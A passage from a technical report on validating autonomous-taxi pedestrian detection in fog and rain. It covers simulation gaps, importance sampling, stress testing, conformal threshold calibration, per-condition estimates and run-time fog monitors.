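| Camera | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Lidar | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Arbe radar | 9.0 | 28.6 |
| Oculii radar | 2.7 | 13.5 |

Simulated fog was far too easy for the camera and both radars, and apparently too hard for the lidar. The table leaves out a fourth camera simulation, which scored the same 38.78 in every condition, including fog, snow and glare, probably because it never changed the images.

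The lidar row is less reliable than it looks, because the real and simulated fog came from different scenes. Several lidar simulations repeat a score of about 33 under different kinds of weather, which suggests this is the score without simulated weather. Fog is unlikely to improve a lidar's performance, so the higher score of 37.6 in real fog implies that those scenes were easier for the lidar. Differences between scenes may also explain part of the camera's gap.

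Mohamed and Huang avoided this problem by running two versions of a detector on the same images. They trained one on clear images from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, and the other on those images with computed fog added. In computed fog, the fog-trained version scored 0.319 and the other 0.264. On 1,140 images of real fog from Bijelic and colleagues' project, the fog-trained version scored 0.063 and the other 0.065. Both scores are very low, partly because the camera and the country were different too. But those differences affected both versions, and the advantage of fog training disappeared. A company that compared the two using computed fog would have confidently expected an improvement that did not appear in real fog.

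More realistic fog images did not improve detection. In 440 comparisons, people judged Mohamed and Huang's images more realistic than those of an older method 93% of the time. But after further training on real fog, a detector first trained on their images scored 0.272 and one first trained on the older images scored 0.279, a difference within the variation between training runs.

### Simulated sensors and learned worlds

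Unlike recorded images, a full simulator can show what would have happened if the taxi had braked earlier, because it recalculates the sensor data each time the car moves. Physics-based simulators calculate this data from a three-dimensional model of the street and equations for each sensor.

The result of a simulated test depends on what the simulation's builders included. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving data, models three densities of fog for camera and lidar but deliberately leaves the radar unaffected. This simplification is reasonable for some research, since fog affects radar less than it affects light. But in these data, a taxi that combines all three sensors would always have one that fog could not disturb, so the test would provide little evidence about whether the taxi is safe in fog. The first release also has no pedestrian labels.

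Simulations can misrepresent objects as well as weather. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compares real roadside lidar data with a digital twin, a simulated copy of a place. Cars in the twin were 15% shorter than real ones and had half as many lidar points. On real validation data, two thirds of the detector's confident pedestrian detections were street clutter missing from the twin. A test inside the twin would not have revealed those false detections.

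World models replace much of the hand-built simulated street with a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and other road users, or ask in words for fog, snow or another time of day. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what the car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

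Waymo also claims an advantage over simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive. Those simulators fail when the simulated car moves far from the original route, because no camera recorded the views from there. A learned model can fill in the missing views plausibly, but if it renders a pedestrian in fog with slightly too much contrast, the image may look perfect and still make the safety test too easy for the detector.

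Only measurements can show how often that happens, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The lidar output needs particular scrutiny because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which has no laser reflections, and Waymo added the ability to generate lidar data in later training. The announcement makes a good case that the system can help engineers find problems, but gives no basis for using the system to estimate how often the taxi misses people in fog.

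### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new software runs in a car that a human or an approved older system is driving. It processes live sensor data and decides what it would do, but cannot steer or brake. The fog, the sensors and the mix of streets are all real, and the software adds almost no risk.

Shadow mode also makes it easier to collect enough driving. The earlier example needed 300 million hours of ordinary driving to include enough fog. A million privately owned cars with the taxi's sensors, each driven for an hour a day, would log those hours in 300 days. The company would still need a way to identify the pedestrians the software missed because, as with other fleet logs, many misses leave no sign. A second kind of sensor can help. In their densest fog, Segonne and Duthon had to label people from thermal images because they were no longer visible in the ordinary camera's images.

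The larger limitation is that the software's decisions don't affect how the taxi moves. A careful driver slows down in fog, so detecting a pedestrian at 15 metres looks harmless in the log, though at 50 km/h the taxi would have hit the same pedestrian. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) cites several studies in which the inputs that caused failures differed between tests on recorded data and tests with the software in control. Shadow mode can measure detection distances well, but the company has to calculate or simulate what would have happened if the software had been driving.

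### Showing that a substitute is valid

A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder makes engineers waste time on problems that exist only in the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Almost all (94%) reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour. They stress that even using several families does not establish which differences would change a test from pass to fail.

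The most direct check is to run the same encounter both in reality and in the substitute, with the same street, pedestrian, camera position and visibility. The detector must also stay the same, because if engineers retrain it on simulated images between the two runs, a difference in the results could come from the retraining rather than the fog.

Comparing overall miss rates is not enough. Suppose the taxi company runs 200 such pairs:

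| | Missed in simulation | Detected in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 2 | 18 |
| Detected in reality | 18 | 162 |

The miss rate is 10% in both the simulation and the real encounters, but the simulator reproduced only 2 of the 20 real misses, the number expected by chance. Its results therefore don't show which encounters are dangerous, and its average miss rate will be wrong when the mix of encounters changes.

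The important number in this table is 18, the count of pedestrians the detector found in simulation but missed in reality. The real miss rate cannot exceed the simulated miss rate plus the rate of these hidden misses. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the company has to show that both rates are small, and it can measure hidden misses only with real encounters. Public data are far too scarce for this. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Foggy Driving, an established collection of real fog images, has 101 images. Even if a simulator matched all of them, the zero-failure bound would allow hidden misses in up to 3% of encounters, which is 30 times the limit.

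Even with simulation, the company still needs about 3,000 real encounters, unless it can justify some other assumption about how the gap between simulation and reality behaves. But those encounters can take place with a parked car and volunteers, as at PAVIN, while the simulator supplies the motion and braking. The company can also compare a continuous quantity, such as the distance of first detection, across pairs of real and simulated encounters. A few dozen pairs may show that the simulator overestimates this distance by 4 metres on average. However, extending that result to the rare encounter in which it overestimates by 20 metres requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

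Measures of image likeness are a poor replacement for any of this. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) warns that they show how similar two images look, not whether a detector interprets them the same way. Likeness scores for lidar data have the same problem. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* matched only the density of points in each part of the scene, without modelling any object, yet its likeness score was as good as the score between two sets of real data.

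A detector can also give the same answer on real and simulated images for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) runs three fixed models, for steering, drivable road and lane lines, on real driving images and on synthetic copies that follow the same camera path frame by frame. A related method, *C-DFF* (2026), checks whether the decisive parts of each pair of images belong to the same kinds of object. It found shifts that comparing outputs alone would not reveal. For example, a detector might find a real pedestrian by the outline of the legs and a simulated one by an unnaturally sharp edge around the coat. Its results on the two would then agree in clear air but probably differ in fog. So far this work has covered neither pedestrian detection nor fog.

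Regulators have a broader procedure. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) developed the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving, which combines simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring in use. Its guidelines require developers to show that a simulation toolchain is credible, and they name five properties to assess:

- capability, meaning what the tools can model and with what risks;
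- accuracy, or how well they reproduce real data;
- correctness of the data and algorithms;
- usability, including the training that operators need;
- fitness for purpose within the given ODD.

The guidelines set no general figure for how accurate simulated fog has to be. The taxi company must propose and justify one, and an assessor should expect the figure to depend on the claim. An error of 5 metres in detection distance may not matter at 20 km/h, but at 50 km/h it can determine whether the taxi stops in time.

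### Estimating a rare failure rate

Even with a perfect simulator, measuring the rate of a rare failure takes many runs. If the miss probability is p, then n independent runs contain np misses on average, and that count varies by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires 100 expected misses, or n = 100/p. That is 100,000 runs at a miss probability of 10⁻³ and 100 million at 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure bound requires fewer runs, because showing that a rate is below a limit takes less data than measuring the rate.

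Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose condition x occurs with probability f(x), and the detector misses the pedestrian in it with probability m(x). The overall miss probability is

p = Σ f(x) m(x)

Now let the simulator choose condition x with a different probability, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

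p = Σ q(x) × [f(x)/q(x)] × m(x)

This is the average, with conditions drawn from q, of the misses multiplied by a weight, w(x) = f(x)/q(x). The company therefore runs n simulations with conditions drawn this way, adds up the weights of the runs that ended in a miss, and divides by n. The estimate is exactly right on average, provided q(x) is above zero wherever a miss can occur.

For example, suppose that 1% of the taxi's encounters in fog take place in very dense fog, where the detector misses one pedestrian in ten, and that it never misses anyone in lighter fog. The overall miss probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. If the company simulates very dense fog in half of its runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 1,900 runs, about 950 have very dense fog and about 95 end in a miss. The estimate is 95 × 0.02 / 1,900 =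 10⁻³, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need roughly 50 times as many runs for the same relative error, because only one in 1,000 would end in a miss instead of one in 20.

Real problems have many more conditions, and nobody knows in advance which combinations cause most of the misses. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. They kept the training manageable by removing long stretches of driving in which nothing affected safety. They then used importance weights to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic, and reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain testing. They also tested a real automated vehicle this way on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The danger came from other drivers'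 behaviour, so the results do not show that testing for failures to see someone in fog can be sped up as much.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and later researchers applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At every step of a simulation, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or a change in the pedestrian's speed. The algorithm receives a large reward if the run ends in a collision and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions using the most likely disturbances it can find.

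The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. If the disturbances are independent, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A collision that requires four missed frames, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻⁴ and ranks above one that requires a single event with probability 10⁻⁶. Engineers can use this ranking to decide which weakness to fix first.

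The search does not measure how often the taxi will crash. If 400 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, that 40% reflects the search method, which repeats whatever worked before. The probability of the most likely failure does not give the rate either, because thousands of less likely variants may add up to much more. Adding up the probabilities of all the distinct failures found gives only a lower limit on the rate. Engineers can still estimate the rate by using the search results to choose q for importance sampling, as long as they also sample elsewhere.

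The agent in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026) shows the same trade-off. One language model writes a scenario, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. The agent then either varies a scenario that caused trouble or tries something new. The scenarios tested a simulated robot with a lidar, which had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The agent and two random generators each produced 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each one 50 times.

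The robot failed more often in the agent's scenarios, and the descriptions helped to identify a cause, which was dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. But the agent usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, and placed obstacles mostly in a few directions. Its scenarios covered less of the range of possible layouts than random generation did, and some broke the limit of ten obstacles. The random generators also produced different success rates, 82.0% of runs with one to ten obstacles and 79.6% with five to ten. Neither figure is the robot's true success rate, because nobody has specified how many obstacles it would meet in use.

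The same applies to a world model. If an engineer asks it for a foggy street with a pedestrian and receives 500 versions, neither f nor q is known, so the engineer has no weights to turn the misses into a rate.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Importance sampling can produce a precise-looking number that depends on one or two runs. In the example above, suppose the detector also misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in lighter fog, so the true miss probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. The 950 runs in lighter fog have a 9% chance of including such a miss. That miss would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 misses in dense fog, and would roughly double the estimate.

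A common check is the effective number of misses, which is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. It is 95 when all the misses occur in dense fog, but falls below 4 if there is also a single miss in lighter fog. A drop like this shows that the estimate is unreliable. A high number can be misleading, though, because in the other 91% of cases the company sees no miss in lighter fog and the number stays high. The company should repeat the estimate with other choices of q, including one that samples lighter fog more heavily.

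The problem grows with the number of conditions because their weights multiply. If ten independent conditions each have a weight between one half and two, the weight of a run can range from about 1/1,000 to about 1,000.

A wrong assumption about exposure is harder to notice. If very dense fog makes up 3% of foggy encounters instead of 1%, the true miss probability is three times the estimate. The stated error will still be 10%, because it covers only random variation in the simulation. More runs would reduce that error without correcting the estimate. The exposure figures have to come from weather records and fleet data for the streets where the taxi drives. If they change, the company can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulations, provided it recorded the conditions of every run.

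The most dangerous simulator error is omitting the physics that causes the failure. If headlight glare blinds the real camera but the simulator doesn't model glare, the detector never misses anyone in simulation. Importance sampling cannot help, because it reweights simulated failures and there are none. A million runs without a miss would easily satisfy the zero-failure bound, but they would not show that the real taxi is safe.

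Engineers can check for this before they trust any passes. They can reconstruct encounters in which the real detector missed someone and see whether it misses them in the simulator too. They can also thicken the fog until no camera could see through it. If the detector still finds the pedestrian, or its score doesn't change, as with the 38.78 in Wang and colleagues' results, the simulated fog is not reaching the sensor.

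## Deciding whether a result in one condition holds in another

Even a valid test is evidence only about the condition in which the company ran it. A taxi fleet collects most of its data in clear weather, so the company will often want to extend those results to rain.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images only, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. The clear images and the others came from different datasets, so the change of condition may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a good score in clear weather is not enough to support a claim about other conditions.

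### Why a guarantee covers only data like its own

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and engineers choose a threshold below which the system discards the box. Conformal methods let them choose this threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate, regardless of how the network works.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the company has scored 99 encounters by how badly the detector performed. If the next encounter comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the worst. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. If the 99 encounters took place in clear weather and the next takes place in rain, the ranks are no longer equally likely, and a rainy encounter might almost always be the worst.

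One version, conformal risk control, picks the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average share of objects missed in n calibration images) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

The last term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With 128 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.4% of the objects in those images at the chosen threshold. With a limit of 1%, the company needs at least 99 calibration images even if the detector misses nothing in them.

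This method controls the error only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a bad threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a stronger guarantee. The company chooses a limit, such as 1%, and an error probability, such as 5%, and then follows three steps:

1. It fixes a list of candidate thresholds, ordered from the strictest to the most lenient.
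2. For each candidate, it calculates a p-value, which is a cautious upper bound on the chance of seeing data this good if the true error rate were above the limit.
3. It starts with the strictest candidate, moves on as long as the p-value is at most 5%, and stops at the first failure. It uses the last candidate that passed.

The chosen threshold then meets the limit with at least 95% probability. The method assumes nothing about the network, but it requires independent calibration data from the same distribution as the data in use.

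*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* shows what can happen when this requirement fails. With a limit of 20% on missed objects, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for each condition brought misses within the limit, but the night-time detector then reported 43 to 117 false objects per image, which would be of little use to a planner. The detector did not find 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold, so no calibration could have met a much stricter limit.

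### What reweighting can repair

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee after a covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the relationship between each input and the right answer stays the same. The method weights each calibration example by how much more or less common its input is in the new setting. In an experiment on the noise of aircraft wing sections, prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82% of the time after a shift. Weighting raised this to 91%.

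*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the idea with two groups whose frequencies change. For the taxi, these can be rainy and dry encounters. Suppose the company has calibrated on 1,000 encounters, 10 of them in rain, and plans to enter a city where 30% of encounters happen in rain. Each rainy encounter gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each dry one gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71.

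Weighting the encounters reduces the effective sample size. The formula for the effective number of misses in importance sampling also works here and gives 1,000²/9,495, so the 1,000 encounters count as only about 105. For a claim about rain alone, the dry encounters have a weight of zero and the effective sample is 10. If the company had recorded no rainy encounters, the weight for rain would be 0.30/0, which is undefined.

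The calculation also assumes that rain is the same in both cities. If the 10 encounters took place in drizzle and the new city has downpours, the weights correct for how often it rains but not for how hard it rains.

The company could avoid that assumption by using the images instead of a weather label, but it would then have to estimate how common each kind of image is. Tibshirani and colleagues did this well with five measurements per example but warn that it is difficult with many more. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), one term in the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the guarantee does not yet cover estimated weights.

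### Moving a threshold into a new condition

Patel and Jung propose a direct test in which the company selects a threshold in one condition and checks whether the same threshold meets the performance target in another. Testing the threshold in the second condition takes at least as many recordings as selecting a new one there, so this doesn't save data. But if the threshold passes, the vehicle doesn't have to recognise the condition while driving, as it would if each condition had its own threshold.

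They trained four copies of PointPillars, a lidar detector, on each of two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. A car counted as detected only if at least three of the four copies found it. They measured uncertainty in two ways. The spatial measure rises when the copies disagree about the position or size of the box, and the existence measure rises when the copies are less confident that a car is there. The system discards any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

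The performance target limits the false acceptance proportion, which Patel and Jung calculated as the share of accepted detections in each frame that were wrong, averaged over all frames. They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added looser limits of 5% and 10% to explore how the test behaves.

They chose each threshold with Learn then Test, applied it to separate data from the new condition, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there. Where the interval lies determines the outcome.

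| Outcome | Confidence interval | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely within the limit | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Choose a new threshold, restrict where the vehicle operates, or compensate elsewhere in the system |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | Record more independent data and treat the condition as unverified |

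Patel and Jung applied thresholds set at near distance to far distance, thresholds set in clear weather to rain, and thresholds set on KITTI to nuScenes. They also tested each pair in reverse. Changing the dataset also changed the detector, so they used that comparison only as a control. No threshold could pass a false-acceptance limit of 0.1% or 0.01%, because even the 0.1% limit requires 2,995 frames without a false acceptance. They tested the other three limits with two uncertainty measures and five random divisions of the data, which gave 240 outcomes.

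With every frame counted as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1% limit, only moving a spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Moves into rain never failed at 1%, but some did at the looser limits.

The thresholds that passed at 1% kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and one passed by rejecting almost everything, so the passes are less reassuring than they look. On nuScenes, the detector had found only 40% of the labelled cars, which included distant and hidden ones, so at most 12% of the labelled cars would have reached the planner.

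#### Why the separation score missed the problem in rain

At the 10% limit, applying a clear-weather threshold for the existence measure in rain raised the false acceptance proportion from 0.09 to 0.17. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of detector uncertainty, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so an engineer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

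This score does not depend on the share of detections that are wrong, which was about 33% in clear weather and 42% in rain. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and one sixth of wrong ones in both conditions. Out of 100 detections in clear weather, it accepts about 40 correct ones and 5.5 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. Out of 100 in rain, it accepts about 35 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so 17% are wrong.

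These illustrative results match the shares that Patel and Jung found when they pooled all accepted detections. The average per frame rose further because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. Rain may not have caused either change, though. A nuScenes recording counts as rainy if its description contains the word "rain", and these recordings also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic.

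A threshold selected in a harder condition can also fail in an easier one. On nuScenes, a larger share of detections was wrong at far distance than at near distance, but an existence threshold selected at far distance exceeded the 1% limit at near distance in three of the five divisions. The uncertainty values had shifted, so the same threshold accepted more of the wrong detections.

### Counting recordings instead of frames

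All these results treat frames as independent, but labelled nuScenes frames half a second apart show the same cars from nearly the same position. For this reason, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which uses the same 6,019 validation frames, bases its confidence intervals on the 150 recordings they come from.

When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, all of them passes at the 10% limit. The increase in rain may be real, but these data cannot establish it.

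At the 1% limit, a company needs at least 299 independent recordings without a false acceptance to select a threshold, and 368 to test it. Testing takes more because the 5% error probability is split between the two ends of the confidence interval. Patel and Jung had only 9 to 12 rain recordings for each purpose. By the zero-failure bound, even 12 recordings without a false acceptance would support a limit of only about 22%.

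The 368 missing recordings, at 20 seconds each, add up to only about two hours of driving, but the company has to spread those two hours over hundreds of separate occasions. Recordings cut from one drive share the same day and weather, so even the number of recordings can overstate the evidence. Short drives on many rainy days and many streets would provide far more evidence than one long drive through a storm.

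The target also covers only false detections, so the company needs a second target for missed objects, such as the pedestrian in the rain. It can use the same test, but it has to calculate the number of recordings for the second target separately.

### Keeping a separate estimate for each situation

CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, keeps a separate Bayesian estimate of the success rate for each situation, so it doesn't transfer results between conditions. Each estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the method then adds the real ones. After s successes in n trials, the estimated success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

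They applied it to YOLOv12, a camera detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a large set of road images. The table shows how well the detector found people. The uncertainty, 2/(n + 2), depends only on n, the amount of data.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
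| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The result in fog has almost no effect on the pooled rate. If the detector had missed all 22 people in fog, the pooled rate would have been 65.30% instead of 65.32%.

Herd and colleagues class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where performance appears adequate but uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 25%. Their model gives a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. However, they treat each person as an independent trial, so the real range is wider if several of the 22 people appear in the same image.

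The overall rate, weighted by exposure, is again 65.3% because the weights come from the same images, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled estimate. The uncertainty is larger because some situations have little data and because how often each situation occurs is also uncertain.

The choice of starting assumption matters only where data are scarce. The fog estimate ranges from 21.7% to 28.3% depending on whether the assumption is pessimistic or optimistic, while the clear-day estimate changes by only 0.04 percentage points. In the extreme case, the test data contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives a detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 67%. The 33% comes entirely from the imaginary success included in the starting assumption, so it would mislead an engineer who read it without the uncertainty.

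Wrong weather labels are a more serious problem. Suppose someone labels clear daytime images of 22 people as fog, and the detector found those people at the clear-day rate. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to about 44%, while its uncertainty would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%. The estimate would be both too high and too precise, which contradicts their conclusion that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false precision.

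### From miss rates in each condition to crashes

A company still has to relate these detection rates to the risk of a crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) do this in *The missing link* by splitting the rate of dangerous misperceptions by condition, weighting each part by exposure to that condition, and adding up the results.

The exposure has to fit the driving situation as well as the local climate. Salay and colleagues point out that rain reduces both visibility and grip. Poor visibility is therefore more common on slippery roads than it is in average weather figures.

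Salay and colleagues' case study uses the PointPillars detector and the KITTI dataset. A car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes up to 55 frames on the way. The tracking software drops the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Five more frames without braking can then cause a crash, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. The study separates crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from ordinary ones.

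| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Weighted by exposure, these give a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per approach, and crowded scenes account for 89% of it. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in crowded scenes than elsewhere, but there were only 67 crowded test frames, so the upper limit on the miss rate is much higher than the measured rate. At the measured rates, crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of the total. The 89% share therefore reflects a lack of evidence, not a weakness of the detector, and the company should collect more crowded frames before it retrains anything.

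The final limit is also far too high to demonstrate safety. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that intersections are 500 metres apart and that each has a stopped car. At 40 km/h, a vehicle would approach 80 stopped cars an hour, and the limit would allow up to 0.008 crashes an hour, about 800 times the average German accident rate.

Even this figure relies on the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If all misses were of this kind, the limit for ordinary scenes would be 6.7% per approach instead of about 1 in 87,000.

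### Conditions with no data

The KITTI data in this case study come from clear summer days, so they cannot be used to estimate a miss rate for rain. Salay and colleagues' formula can take such a rate as an input but cannot produce one. Their template also puts every unlisted condition into the ordinary group, so if the company forgets to list rain, rain gets the ordinary miss rate. Salay and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing the group further.

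The other methods also lack the data they need. Patel and Jung's test requires recordings from the new condition. CUBICS would return only its starting assumption, a detection rate of 50% with an uncertainty of 100%. The overall estimate leaves out any situation that nobody has defined.

Driving in rain without labelling the recordings would not be enough either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that labelled data from the old condition and unlabelled data from the new one do not determine accuracy in the new one without some assumption about how the two conditions differ. Months of unlabelled recordings would show the company what its sensors record in rain, but not how many pedestrians its detector misses there.

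Some evidence from one environment can still count in another, given a suitable assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven without failure in one environment and then moves to a related one. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from the new driving with a reduced amount of the old evidence. The old evidence is reused on the basis of a belief, held with some uncertainty, that the new environment is no worse than the old one.

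This approach suits a move between two similar cities. It offers little support for a move from clear weather into fog, because the physics of light gives good reason to expect worse performance. The effect of light rain is less obvious, but the company would still need to explain why it expects the detector to perform no worse there. The most convincing explanation would include measurements in rain.

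## Limiting use and detecting bad conditions while operating

A company that hasn't measured how its detector performs in fog can choose not to drive in fog. ISO 21448 lets developers restrict a function as well as improve it. The company can take fog out of the ODD, have the taxi slow down or stop when it meets fog, or add a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

The first three options work only if a person or system recognises the fog in time. A dispatcher can keep the fleet in the depot when forecasters expect fog, but forecasts miss some local fog, such as banks that drift off a river. The taxi therefore also needs a run-time monitor, a function that checks during operation whether the perception system is still in conditions it can handle.

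### How exclusion moves the burden of proof

In the earlier example, fog makes up 0.1% of operating hours and has a budget of 10⁻⁸ hazardous misses per hour of operation, so the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000. Suppose the taxi now gets safely off the road whenever its monitor recognises fog, and the monitor recognises 99% of it. Unrecognised fog then makes up 0.001% of operating hours, so the same budget allows 10⁻³ misses per hour of that fog instead of 10⁻⁵. At one pedestrian per 100 fog hours, the detector may miss up to one pedestrian in ten.

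The company still has to prove the 99%. The table shows how many failure-free trials this and other ways of dividing the burden require, at 95% confidence for each figure separately.

| Fog the monitor recognises | Pedestrians the detector may miss in the rest | Fog onsets needed | Encounters needed in unrecognised fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
| 90% | 1% | 29 | 299 |
| 99% | 10% | 299 | 29 |
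| 99.9% | All | 2,995 | 0 |

Engineers can test the monitor without anyone stepping in front of a car. A human can drive the car into fog, or the car can be parked beside an instrument that measures visibility. But collecting 299 independent onsets is slow. One fog often covers a whole city, so a thousand taxis entering it provide closer to one onset than to a thousand. At 20 foggy nights a year, a single city would take 15 years to supply all 299. Collecting them in one year would take 15 such cities with unrelated weather.

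The requirement in the last column is harder to meet than it looks, because those encounters must happen in fog that the monitor fails to recognise. If the monitor misses 1% of all fog, the company would need about 2,900 natural encounters in fog of every kind to get 29 in unrecognised fog, almost as many as it needed without a monitor. The monitor saves testing only if engineers can reproduce the unrecognised fog on purpose, or can justify assuming that the detector does no worse in it than in other fog.

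The assumption is doubtful, since the cases the monitor misses may be the worst ones. On an unlit road, fog may produce a dark, smooth image that a monitor could mistake for an empty road at night. A pedestrian in that fog would be just as hard to detect. If the detector missed half the pedestrians in unrecognised fog, the taxi would use five times its fog budget, even though the monitor recognised 99% of fog as promised.

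Counting onsets also leaves out the delay in recognising them. If a typical fog lasts three hours and the monitor takes a minute to recognise each one, 0.56% of fog hours go unrecognised even if the monitor never misses an onset. That is more than half of the permitted 1%, and at 50 km/h the taxi travels over 800 metres in that minute.

### What a monitor can measure

A visibility estimator measures the condition that degrades perception. It can compare the contrast of objects at known distances, such as mapped street lamps, or count the laser pulses that come back early from droplets. It gives a distance in metres, which engineers can check against an instrument. But it reacts only to the conditions its designers had in mind. An estimator that measures fog may not react to low sun, and it will not react to an unusual road user, such as a person on a skateboard.

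Out-of-distribution detection doesn't require a list of conditions. It compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference is large. One way to measure the difference is to calculate how far the network's internal activations are from those the training images produced. However, this method can flag harmless inputs and miss dangerous ones. For example, if the training data included fog, a foggy image may not raise an alarm even if the network never learned to find people in fog.

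Researchers often summarise such monitors by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random foggy image scores as more unusual than a random clear one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, even a monitor with a value of 0.95 would raise an alarm on half of all clear images when set to catch 99% of foggy ones. Under the same assumption, catching 99% with false alarms on only one clear image in 1,000 would take a value of about 0.99994. Averaging over many frames reduces random noise but doesn't correct an error that persists throughout the scene.

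False alarms matter because fog is rare. If the monitor raised a false alarm in 1% of clear hours, ten of every eleven hours of alarm would be false. Engineers would then be under pressure to raise the threshold, which would make the monitor miss more fog.

A third kind of monitor measures disagreement between models or sensors, such as Patel and Jung's four copies of a lidar detector. Their ROC value in rain was 0.856. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that removed 99% of the wrong detections would also remove about 80% of the correct ones. Copies trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, and if none of them detects a pedestrian, there is no disagreement to measure.

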